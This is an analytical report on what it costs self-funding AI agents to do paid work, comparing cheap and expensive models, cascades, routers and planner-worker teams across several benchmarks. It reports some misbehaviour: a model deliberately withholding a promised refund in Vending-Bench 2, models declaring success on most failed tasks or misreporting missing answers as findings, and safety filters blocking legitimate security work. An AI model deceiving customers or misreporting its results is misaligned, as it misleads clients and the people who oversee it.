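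Training and outside evidence can make small models better verifiers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave nominally weaker reviewers the results of official tests on a stronger agent's code. Five of the six reviewers became better at both catching bad code and accepting good code, and two judged all 122 cases correctly. But official tests are rarely available on a real job. When Guo and colleagues used automatic error checks and generated tests instead, most wrongful rejections of good code came when these checks were inconclusive and the reviewer had to decide.

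An agent can also run a cheap check first and pay for a stronger one only when the result is unclear, as *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) recommends. A larger model could do the stronger check and could also take over the job after a failure.

### What $10,000 of attempts could buy

In July 2026, METR published a study of how much agents could improve a program when they had a large budget for experiments. The test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR started six models from the 78th record, by which point contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to 85.56 seconds. Each model could use 32 high-end GPUs and spend up to $10,000 on tokens and experiments over five days.

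To find out what people would have charged for the same progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a model estimate the labour behind each record. Together, these suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

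| Model | Confirmed improvement | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress during their runs, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will sometimes keep one that was fast only by luck. A noisy measurement is like a verifier that can accept bad results, and the risk of accepting one grows with each attempt.

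For these two models, a large budget did not make up for a lack of capability. The better models had trouble covering their costs too. At the human rate, Opus 4.8's improvement would be worth about $3,750, against a budget of $10,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of that improvement and about half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes were tailored too closely to the contest's exact target.

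The dollar figures are uncertain because METR had little evidence about the cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people could achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. Experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs. METR thinks a better setup would have been much cheaper but probably wouldn't have produced larger improvements.

The study also covers only one contest, and its clearest contrast is between older and newer frontier models, not between cheap and expensive models released at the same time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which had come out since.

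### Which kinds of work are cheap to check?

A small model has the best chance of catching up where a cheap verifier rejects nearly all bad work.

| Kind of work | Usual check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematical proofs | A proof-checking program | The formal statement may not match what the client meant |
| Self-contained programs | A thorough set of tests | Tests can miss errors or reject good programs |
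| Faster or cheaper software | Repeated measurements | Chance variation can look like progress |
| Changes to existing software | Existing tests and a code review | Tests may not cover the new requirement |
| Questions with one short answer | A vote among several attempts | The most common answer may be wrong |
| Reports, advice and design | A reader's judgement | Expert readers are expensive, and models share blind spots |

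Even software tests can be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different verdicts on the same program. In a set of programming contest problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the set listed as correct. If a test rejects a correct program, the agent has to pay for another attempt, which is cheap with a small model, but if a test accepts a faulty program, the agent can lose its fee and its reputation.

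Extra attempts soon stop helping when no automatic test can identify the correct answer. Brown and colleagues increased Llama-3-8B's attempts at mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000 each. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which the best selection method picked a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

The most promising jobs for a small model are therefore those that come with the client's own acceptance test, such as writing a program that must produce specified outputs. The agent can discard failed attempts and deliver only work that passes. But a client with a reliable test can safely buy from almost anyone, so the agent would compete with every other seller who can afford a few cheap attempts.

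## Can an agent combine small and large models?

Retrying a job with a small model wastes money if the model can almost never do it. An agent could give such jobs to a large model and use the small one for the rest. Developers combine models in three main ways. A router picks a model for each job before the work starts. A cascade tries the small model first and moves up to the large one if the result fails a check. In a planner-worker team, a large model breaks the job into steps and small models carry them out.

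| Arrangement | What goes in | What decides | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | The job description, sometimes with the record so far | A predictor trained on past jobs, or a fixed rule | It misjudges how hard the job is |
| Cascade | The small model's attempt | A check, such as a set of tests or a time limit | The check accepts bad work, or the small model rarely succeeds |
| Planner and workers | The whole job | The large model, which writes the plan | The plan is poor, or the workers' mistakes cost more than they save |

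### When a cascade beats the large model alone

Let c(small) and c(large) be the cost of one attempt on each model, v the cost of a check, and p the small model's success rate. Suppose the check is never wrong. The agent always pays for the small model's attempt and the check, and it pays for the large model only when the small one fails. The average cost of a job is therefore

c(small) + v + (1 − p) × c(large)

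which is less than c(large) when

c(small) + v < p × c(large)

In the earlier example, the small model succeeds 30% of the time at $0.20 an attempt, the large model succeeds 80% of the time at $5 an attempt, and a check costs $0.09. Trying the small model first and checking its answer costs $0.29 a job and avoids an average of $1.50 in large-model costs, so the cascade saves $1.21 a job. It would save money as long as the small model succeeded on more than 6% of jobs.

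A faulty check can undo the benefit of combining the models. The next table assumes that the large model can do every job the small one can, and that the two faulty checks also reject 10% of good results. Earnings do not subtract the cost of finding the job.

| | Average cost | Jobs done well | Expected earnings at a $20 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | $5.00 | 80% | $11.00 |
| Cascade, perfect check | $3.79 | 80% | $12.21 |
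| Cascade, check accepts 10% of bad results | $3.59 | 75% | $11.41 |
| Cascade, check accepts 45% of bad results | $2.37 | 57.5% | $9.14 |

The worst check produces the lowest bill, because each bad result it passes saves the agent an attempt on the large model. An agent that tracked only its token costs would think the cascade was working well. But with the worst check, at any fee above about $12, the agent would earn more by using only the large model. With the better of the two faulty checks, that threshold is about $28.

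A cascade also costs more in the worst case. In the example, a job costs $5.29 instead of $5 when the small model fails, which happens 70% of the time. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes cascades as ill-suited to strict budgets for this reason. An agent with $5.10 left could afford one attempt on the large model, but not if it had to try the small model first and that attempt failed.

### A cascade on real software faults

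In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) paired GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) with GLM-4.7 (355 billion), both open-weight models from Z.ai. They ran each model once on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults from real software projects. They then used the records from 466 faults to calculate what a cascade would have cost if GLM-4.7 had started from scratch whenever the smaller model failed the tests or ran for two hours.

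The cascade fixed 73.4% of faults, compared with 71.2% for GLM-4.7 alone, and used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours. However, the average time per fault rose from 42 to 85 minutes.

The saving is modest given that the small model fixed about 43% of the full set by itself. This is partly because it mostly fixed easy faults, which also take the large model the fewest GPU-hours. GLM-4.7 averaged 4.3 GPU-hours per easy fault and 6.4 for each of the others. The cascade saved 33.5% on the easy faults but only about 8.5% on the rest. The formula above assumes that the large model uses the same number of GPU-hours on every job, so it will usually overstate the saving.

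The saving also depends on a perfect check, since Zhou and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests.

An agent should apply a cascade to whole jobs rather than to single steps. *Brick* (2026) points out that a cascade at every step starts again from the cheapest model, even if that model has just failed. The agent keeps paying for rejected attempts.

### Choosing the model in advance

A router that predicts well avoids the wasted attempt. Zhou and colleagues simulated a router that was given the official difficulty rating of every fault and sent the hard ones straight to GLM-4.7. It saved 17.9%, only 1.5 percentage points more than the cascade. When a router always chose the wrong model, the system cost about 1.5% more than GLM-4.7 alone. Good predictions added little because only 9% of the benchmark's faults were hard. They would be more useful to an agent that bids for difficult work.

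Reported savings were much larger for early systems. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026) cites reported savings of up to 98% for FrugalGPT, a cascade from 2023, and reports that RouteLLM, a router from 2024, cut costs by more than half while preserving quality. Both systems were built for separate questions, where a wrong choice of model affects only one answer.

In *RSI-Router*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both systems on agent tasks. The large model was DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, the cheap model in earlier examples, and the small one was Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows success rates and the cost of running the whole test set for three of their five benchmarks: simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0).

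| System | Household tasks | Software faults | Command-line work |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash alone | 90.6%, $1.50 | 83.3%, $3.46 | 40.0%, $17.10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 65.6%, $0.13 | 62.5%, $0.69 | 5.3%, $0.17 |
| FrugalGPT | 86.8%, $1.21 | 68.4%, $2.07 | 21.8%, $9.52 |
| RouteLLM | 84.4%, $1.16 | 72.9%, $2.68 | 40.0%, $17.10 |
| RSI-Router | 98.4%, $0.37 | 84.4%, $3.18 | 46.7%, $14.02 |

FrugalGPT saved money but lost 15 points on software faults and 18 on command-line work. RouteLLM matched the large model on command-line work but cost exactly the same.

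Li and colleagues' own system, RSI-Router, did better by choosing a model for each part of a job. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, studied records of past runs and sorted the steps into subtasks, such as finding the faulty code, repairing it and checking the repair. It then assigned each subtask to one of the two models and wrote short instructions to help that model avoid its usual mistakes. Across the five benchmarks, the system cut costs by 8% to 82% and did at least as well as the large model.

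Some of these gains are fragile. On software faults, the system succeeded only one more time than V4.1 Flash in 96 runs. Li and colleagues also reported the cheapest configuration that matched the large model on the test tasks, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

The reported costs leave out the search for a good router. Codex proposed 24 candidates over six rounds, and Li and colleagues tested each one twice on 64 software faults, about 3,000 runs in total. At roughly 10 cents a run, the search cost about $300. The finished router saved less than a cent per fault, so an agent would have to fix around 35,000 faults to recover the money.

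### The cost of changing models during a job

Switching models partway through a job can forfeit the discount on cached text, because the new model can't use the old one's cache and has to read the whole record at full price. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, analysed 600 published records of coding agents and calculated that, under near-ideal conditions, 98.6% of the text the agents read would come from a cache. With that much text cached, switching to a small model for a single round saves money only if its price for new text is below the large model's price for cached text. For example, switching to a model at a fifth of the large model's list price loses money if the large model's cached text costs a tenth of its list price.

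Halfway through the earlier one-hour job, the record holds about 80,000 tokens, and the next round adds 2,000 tokens of new text to read and 1,000 to write.

| Model for the next round | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, with the record cached | $0.036 | $0.040 | $0.08 |
| Opus 5.5, with nothing cached | $0.328 | $0.020 | $0.35 |
| V4.1 Flash at peak, with nothing cached | $0.025 | $0.001 | $0.03 |

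Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, but switching to it for one round would cost more than four times as much as staying with Fable. Switching to V4.1 Flash would still save money, even though new text costs more on it than cached text does on Fable. Kumar and Pandey's rule leaves out the savings on text the model writes, which are large when switching from Fable to V4.1 Flash.

An agent can avoid the problem by choosing a model once and keeping it. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a router that chose only at the first turn cost 19.2% less than one that chose at every turn, but its accuracy was 5.7 points lower.

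### Large planners and small workers

Planner-worker teams give each model its own record, so the small model doesn't have to read everything the large one has read. The worker does most of the expensive reading because it goes through the tools' output round after round. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* that workers cost a median of six times as much as planners across five kinds of task, so using a cheap model as the worker saves much more than using one as the planner. Teams of two different models matched the best single-model team at 1.4 to 12 times lower cost.

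The results depended heavily on which models were paired. Jiang and colleagues compared each mixed team with a blend of the two single-model teams at the same average cost. On software faults, GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax's M2.7 scored 44 points above the blend, while Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1 scored 36 points below it. An agent would probably have to test a pairing on its own kind of work before relying on it.

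*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) examines what the planner contributes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed GPT-5-mini, a much cheaper model, as it worked on 200 software faults. Sonnet did not read the files itself. It instructed GPT-5-mini to gather information, wrote a plan from its reports and reviewed the finished repair.

| Arrangement | Faults repaired |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 51% |
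| GPT-5-mini works, Sonnet 4.6 only reviews | 53% |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini works, Sonnet 4.6 plans and reviews | 62% |

Planning accounted for nearly all the improvement. The full team used about 6,600 Sonnet tokens and 60,000 GPT-5-mini tokens per fault, compared with about 30,000 tokens for Sonnet alone. Ignoring caching, the team is cheaper if a GPT-5-mini token costs less than 39% of a Sonnet token.

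Dividing the work brings little benefit without a more capable planner. When GPT-5-mini filled both roles, it repaired 21 of 50 faults, one fewer than it did alone. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), using Sonnet 4.6 in both roles raised success from 72.7% to 74.8% but cost 43% more.

In a harder test, small workers were less useful for writing code. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild whole programs by experimenting with a working copy whose code they couldn't see. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led teams of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model. The teams did better than Sol alone when Luna explored the program's behaviour, but worse when Luna wrote the code. Liu's workers may have succeeded because they were making small repairs from detailed plans, whereas Sol had to fit together large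 pieces written by others.

These teams also cost more than Sol working alone. With Luna as explorers, they achieved 47.5% of an all-Sol team's improvement for 13.9% of its extra cost. That is a good deal for an agent whose clients pay for better work, but not for one trying to reduce its bills. Cheaper workers also didn't make up for a weaker leader. GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of the family, still scored 10.3% below Sol alone when it led a team of Lunas.

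An agent can also reverse the roles, so that the small model runs the job and calls a large one for advice when it can't solve a problem. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 41.2% of difficult web-research questions with advice from Opus 4.6, compared with 19.7% alone. The pair scored 29% below Sonnet 4.6 but cost 85% less. In fixing software faults, Sonnet with an Opus adviser scored 2.7 points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less. However, Anthropic turned off Sonnet's extended reasoning only in the version with the adviser, which may explain some of the saving.

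Even short advice from a large model can be expensive, because the model has to read about the problem first. If V4.1 Flash sent Fable 5.2 the full record halfway through the example hour, the consultation would cost about 67 cents. That is nearly five times the cost of running V4.1 Flash for the whole hour, but only a seventh of the cost of running Fable 5.2 instead. The small model also has to recognize when it needs help, and models often miss their own mistakes.

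### The argument for small models by default

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue that agents should use small models for most of their work and call large ones sparingly. They call a model small if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

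"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" argues that an agent uses only a narrow part of what a general model can do. Most of its calls are repetitive, such as filling in a tool's inputs in a fixed format, and a small model can learn to do this reliably. By the paper's estimate, serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Retraining the small model for a new task takes a few GPU-hours. The developer can group similar calls from the agent's own records, train a small model on each group and replace the large model one task at a time.

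Belcak and colleagues respond to the objection that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. They reply that developers can train the small model for the task, let it reason for longer and break the work into simpler steps. The results above support this only in part. Working alone, Qwen3.5-9B completed 5% of the command-line tasks, but it was useful for parts of them once Codex had divided the work and written instructions.

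Another objection is that large, centralised services can be cheaper per token because they keep their hardware busy, while a specialised model often sits idle and someone must pay to set it up. Belcak and colleagues accept that this may be right, but they expect better scheduling and falling set-up costs to help small models. The objection is strong for a single self-funding agent, because a mostly idle rented GPU costs far more for the same work than paying for V4.1 Flash by the token. V4.1 Flash is far too big for a consumer device, so the cheapest choice for such an agent may not be a small model as Belcak and colleagues define it.

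Training also takes data that a new agent lacks. Belcak and colleagues suggest 10,000 to 100,000 examples. An agent that did three jobs a day with 60 calls each would need about two months to collect 10,000 examples, and they would cover many different tasks. The third objection that Belcak and colleagues consider is that the industry has already invested heavily in large models, and they concede that this head start might be decisive.

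### Should an agent use cheaper models as its money runs out?

In October 2024, Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, observed that an agent would know how long its resources would last and could accept lower accuracy to make them last longer. The 2026 documentation for Conway Research's *Automaton* describes a scheme of this kind, with four levels set by the agent's credit balance:

| Level | What the agent does |
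|---|---|
| Normal | Uses a frontier model |
| Low compute | Moves to a cheaper model, checks in less often and drops inessential tasks |
| Critical | Uses as little inference as possible while looking for any source of revenue |
| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

Bardo's *Model routing*, a design specification for agents that trade cryptocurrency, also gives cost more weight as an agent approaches "death". Both documents describe how the agents should behave, but neither gives evidence that the rule keeps them running longer.

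Switching to a cheaper model clearly saves money while an agent is waiting for work. Suppose it checks for messages every hour, reading 20,000 tokens and writing 200 each time. This costs about $4 a day on Fable 5.2, because the standard cache expires between checks. The same checks cost 15 cents a day on V4.1 Flash at peak prices. Not counting the server, $10 would last two and a half days on Fable and more than two months on V4.1 Flash.

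On paid work, the switch can either prevent the agent from going bankrupt or cause it to. Suppose the agent has $10 left and uses the earlier pair of models, which succeed 30% and 80% of the time. Each job also has bidding and server costs, which are the same for both models. The table shows the chance that the agent runs out of money before anyone pays it.

| Overheads per job | Attempts affordable, small | Attempts affordable, large | Ruin, small | Ruin, large |
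|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 33 | 1 | Under 0.001% | 20% |
| $1.80 | 5 | 1 | 17% | 20% |
| $4.00 | 2 | 1 | 49% | 20% |

If finding work costs little, the small model gives the agent many more chances to be paid. With overheads of $4, the small model allows only one extra attempt, and the agent is more than twice as likely to go broke as with the large one. At the same overheads and a $20 fee, its expected income also falls, from $7 a job with the large model to $1.80 with the small one. Bad reviews from its time on the small model could also reduce its income after its balance recovers.

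The critical level in Automaton's scheme is especially risky because the agent would have the least inference available for what may be its hardest task, finding a new source of revenue. A safer rule would cut idle spending first and reserve enough money for one good attempt with the large model. The agent would then choose a model based on each job's fee, overheads and difficulty, as well as its own balance.

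The agent should make that choice before accepting the job, because if it runs out of money halfway through, it will have nothing to deliver. *ProgRouter* (2026) estimates progress as the work goes on, to help an agent stay within its budget when it doesn't know how hard the later steps will be.

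## How do cheap and expensive models compare on tests of paid work?

Most of the success rates in the earlier examples were assumptions or came from programming tests. Several groups have built tests from a wider range of work that clients or employers pay for. Where they also publish the cost of the runs, we can estimate how much money each model would have left after paying for its tokens.

### Freelance projects

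The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, contains 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including 3D design, architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief and files and the work a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

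The projects were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, and took more than 6,000 hours of labour, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The average project therefore took about 25 hours and paid $600, or about $24 an hour, which is a fifth of what Ord's human engineers charged.

When the index launched in 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. It would have earned $1,720, according to Scale AI. Those six projects paid an average of $287, less than half the overall average, so Manus would have earned only 1.2% of the total pay.

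The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the top rate had risen to 15.8% by mid-2026. Each agent had a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised its drafts. Spending was capped at $50 a project, or $150 with Claude Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The Center set these caps high enough that most projects would finish without reaching them, so they are an upper limit on the cost. The table shows what would remain if an agent spent the whole cap, or half of it, on an average project.

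| Per project | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 15.8% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| Expected income at a $600 fee | $95 | $50 | $38 |
| Surplus if it spends the whole cap | −$55 | $0 | −$13 |
| Surplus if it spends half the cap | $20 | $25 | $13 |
| Surplus at half the cap and a $287 fee | −$30 | −$1 | −$7 |

Fable 5 completes almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, but at these costs Opus earns more per project and per dollar spent. Fable earns more per project only when the fee is above $667 if each agent spends half its cap, or above $1,333 if each spends the whole cap. The last row may be the most realistic, since Manus completed mostly cheap projects, but six successes are too few to tell whether later models do the same.

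All three models were expensive, and none of the eight systems in the Center's chart is open-weight, so the index doesn't show how a cheap model would do. But a cheap model could break even with a low success rate. If it could attempt each project for $3 and the fee were $600, it would need to complete only one project in 200.

The Center for AI Safety also found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as jobs took people longer, which conflicts with the idea that longer jobs are harder. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took minutes to finish some coding and digital art jobs that would have taken a person hours. The crossover lengths calculated earlier may therefore hold for software but not for a freelance market as a whole, where an agent would do better to choose jobs by type than by length.

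### Programming jobs

Agents have done far better on paid programming. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, released in February 2025, contains 1,488 jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients paid $1 million in total. The model writes code for some jobs and chooses the best of several freelancers' proposals for others. It earns a job's original price if its code passes the tests or its choice matches the one the client's manager made. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at launch, earned about $403,000.

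That was about 40% of the available money, compared with Manus's 1.2% on the Remote Labor Index eight months later. Most of the gap probably comes from the kind of work. An agent can read and run code directly, but to make a 3D model or an animation, it has to operate graphical software and judge the result by eye.

### Office work

AA-Briefcase, the set of 91 office tasks on which Fable 5 met every criterion only 3% of the time, also covers cheap models, which makes it useful for comparing costs. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks, in data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. An agent must search emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and spreadsheets, some of which contradict each other, and produce documents such as financial models and board presentations.

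The average cost of a task ranged from about 4 cents on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the predecessor of V4.1 Flash, to more than $31 on Fable 5. The expensive models weren't always slower. Opus 4.8 took about 24 minutes a task, compared with about 25 for MiniMax's M3 and about 20 for the open-weight GLM-5.2.

Graders check each piece of work against a list of criteria and compare its analysis and presentation with those of another model's work. Artificial Analysis combines the results into an Elo score. In an ordinary Elo rating, the difference between two scores gives the share of contests each side is expected to win. Arize lists scores of 1587 for Fable 5, 1356 for Opus 4.8 and 1266 for GLM-5.2. If the combined score works the same way, Opus 4.8 would beat GLM-5.2 in 63% of contests, and Fable 5 would beat GLM-5.2 in 86%.

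This lets us estimate earnings when clients buy the better of two submissions. Suppose an agent has one rival, which uses GLM-5.2, and the winner gets the whole fee.

| | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Cost per task | $2.40 | $10.40 | $31 |
| Expected surplus at a $50 fee | $23 | $21 | $12 |
| Expected surplus at a $100 fee | $48 | $52 | $55 |
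| Expected surplus at a $500 fee | $248 | $303 | $401 |
| Income per dollar spent at a $100 fee | $21 | $6 | $3 |

Fable 5 earns more per job than GLM-5.2 at any fee above $79, but GLM-5.2 earns more per dollar spent at every fee. GLM-5.2 already wins half the time, so Fable 5 can win at most twice as often, yet it costs 13 times as much.

If the client paid only for perfect work, however, an agent on Fable 5 would lose money even at a $900 fee.

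Cheap and expensive models also fail in different ways. Artificial Analysis found that less capable models most often missed relevant files, submitted something unusable or submitted nothing. More capable models more often overlooked a requirement, including some deep in the source files. An agent can check at little cost that a file exists and opens, so a small model could catch many of its failures before delivery. That would help it avoid a bad review, but it would still have no usable work to sell.

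The most expensive model no longer comes first in the newest scores. In early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's mid-priced model, led the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with 1811 points, followed by Opus 5.5 with 1796 and Fable 5.2 with 1781. The gap between Sonnet and Fable is slightly larger than their margins of error. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly judged from general use that Fable 5.2 is worth choosing over Opus 5.5 for hard, complex or long tasks, but is not appreciably better for most others.

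GDPval, a test by OpenAI, also covers office work, with tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the experts rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's on nearly half of the tasks. A month later, Manus scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests use tasks from real occupations and compare the AI's work with a professional's, so the choice of tasks can change the result about twentyfold.

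*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed both tests and concluded that their tasks are too well defined and self-contained to show whether AI could take over a whole profession. This is less of a problem for a self-funding agent, which could work like a freelancer and earn its living from separate, well-defined pieces of work instead of handling everything that comes with a job.

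### Difficult specialist work

An expensive model has the most to gain on jobs that few other models can do. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, released GDPx in November 2026 to test models on such jobs, using 206 tasks in fields including chip design, law, finance and cybersecurity. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 at 16.4%. The best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%.

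In a plot of each model's score against its cost, OpenAI's models scored highest at almost every level of spending. At the very lowest level, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash narrowly scored highest. An agent with very little to spend would therefore do best with V4.1 Flash, but it would have to find the few tasks in these fields that the model can do.

Some of the expensive models' failures came from safety filters, which sometimes stopped Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. Kan and colleagues think Gemini 4 Neon led in biology partly for this reason. An agent using a filtered model could accept a legitimate security job, pay to run the model for half of it, and then have the filter block the rest.

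### Charging agents for their tokens

Few tests deduct the cost of running the model from what it earns. Qu and colleagues wrote that the lack of tests measuring both revenue and running costs makes it harder to judge whether agents can support themselves. *ClawWork* (2026), a simulation from a research group at the University of Hong Kong, is an exception. Each agent starts with $10, pays for its tokens as it uses them and must earn enough from GDPval tasks to stay solvent.

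Each simulated day, the agent chooses between working and learning. Learning earns nothing but may help with later tasks. HKUDS's *ClawWork Economic Survival Protocol* sets the pay at up to $5,000 a task, depending on the task's value and the quality of the work. A language model grades the work, and anything that scores below 0.6 out of 1 earns nothing.

A copy of the *ClawWork* leaderboard includes full financial accounts for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which ranked sixth and seventh. Both stayed solvent by a wide margin.

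| | Qwen3-Max | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $10,781 | $10,483 |
| Cost of tokens | $8.26 | $21.99 |
| Income minus tokens | $10,773 | $10,461 |
| Income per dollar of tokens | $1,305 | $477 |

Kimi K2.5 spent 2.7 times as much on tokens as Qwen3-Max and earned slightly less. Qwen3-Max finished $312 ahead, but only $14 of that came from its lower token costs.

These profits are far too large to indicate what an agent could earn. The leaderboard's hourly rates imply that Qwen3-Max made its $10,781 in about ten hours, which was possible because the simulation supplied a steady stream of tasks and paid for them at human wages. Kimi K2.5 would have covered its token costs even if every task had paid 1/400 as much. *ClawWork* therefore supports the narrow claim that token costs will not bankrupt an agent if clients accept a cheap model's office work at anything near human prices.

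Whether clients would accept the work is much less certain, because models grade work more leniently than people do. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to agree with human evaluators on work by earlier models. The judge then accepted two to three times as much of the newer models' work as people did.

| | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
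|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5: share of projects accepted | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.5: surplus at a $600 fee and $50 cost | −$13 | $57 |
| Opus 4.8: share of projects accepted | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Opus 4.8: surplus at a $600 fee and $50 cost | $0 | $63 |

The automated judge's scores would make both models look comfortably profitable. The judge overrated work because checking a project requires the same skills as doing it. For example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude, and a judge had to open the 3D file to see that. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so automated scores are better evidence of which model is ahead than of whether any of them makes money.

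### Running a simulated shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, released Vending-Bench in early 2025 to see whether models could run a business for months. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock. The cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku lost money, finishing with about $370. But OpenAI's GPT-4o mini finished with about $580, while the much more expensive GPT-4o finished with about $335.

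The results varied greatly from run to run, which matters because a self-funding agent would get only one. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended its worst run with slightly less than it started with, after mistakes such as assuming an order had arrived when it hadn't.

Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation to a full year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 and the open-weight GLM-5 with about $4,400. An agent choosing between them would have to weigh the extra $3,600 against a larger token bill. Opus 4.6 also saved money by promising a customer a refund and then deliberately not sending it. The simulated customer had no way to warn others, so dishonesty was probably more profitable than it would be in a real shop.

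### Partial credit and payable work

Many tests give a model partial credit for a task, but clients may not. Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work show this difference especially clearly, because its staff graded the results by the standard they apply to colleagues.

In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count this as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In November, Hong found that Fable 5.2 had reached 82% while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, but no model met the employee standard on any task.

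A model can score high yet produce little acceptable work if a client insists on every criterion, assuming the model has the same independent chance of meeting each one.

| Average share of criteria met | All 5 met | All 10 met | All 20 met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 12% | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

A model that scores 82% meets about a quarter more of the criteria than one that scores 65%, but on jobs with ten criteria it produces ten times as much fully acceptable work.

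Some criteria are easier than others, and Hong and colleagues note that models may collect most of their points on the easy ones. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set its token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It didn't detect the problem and reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

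Zapier, which makes software for automating office work, found the same problem on tasks that span several business applications. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* counts a task as complete only if every check passes. In one analysis, a Claude Opus model had declared success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%. A freelance agent that behaved this way would send most of its failed work to clients and bill them for it. In Epoch's tests, according to Hong, models also preferred their own work to better work by people.

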